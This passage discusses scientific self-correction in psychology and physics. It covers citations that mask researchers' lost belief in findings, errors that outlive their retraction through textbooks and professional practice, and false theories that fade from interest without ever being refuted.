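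*Psychology, replication & beyond* gives a similar account, comparing disputes in psychology to trench warfare. But Meehl's contrast is too sharp. No experiment has refuted supersymmetry, and physicists too may stop working on it without settling whether it is true.

Citation records can hide a loss of belief in a finding. Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers on a topic stop believing its main finding and quietly move to other work, while the other 40 keep citing it favourably. All the citations are still favourable, although most of the group has rejected the finding. Researchers may also lose faith in their own work without telling anyone. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* describes a project in which psychologists publicly explained why they no longer trusted findings they had published. By April 2020 the papers reporting those findings had 1,559 citations, including 740 for one paper.

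An error can also persist after researchers stop citing the paper that contains it. Textbooks often rely on one influential paper instead of several independent tests, so students may learn a claim that specialists have abandoned. Doctors or teachers may keep using a method for years without reading or citing the research behind it.

However, many published errors probably do little harm because hardly anyone uses the findings that contain them. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years. Its simulations of research therefore concentrate replication on the findings that attract the most interest.

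A false theory can fade because researchers lose interest in it, but this is a poor substitute for refuting it. Fading leaves no clear record of what was wrong, so a new generation may spend years testing the same idea again. Researchers can also lose interest in a true theory because it has gone out of fashion or nobody can think of a good way to test it.
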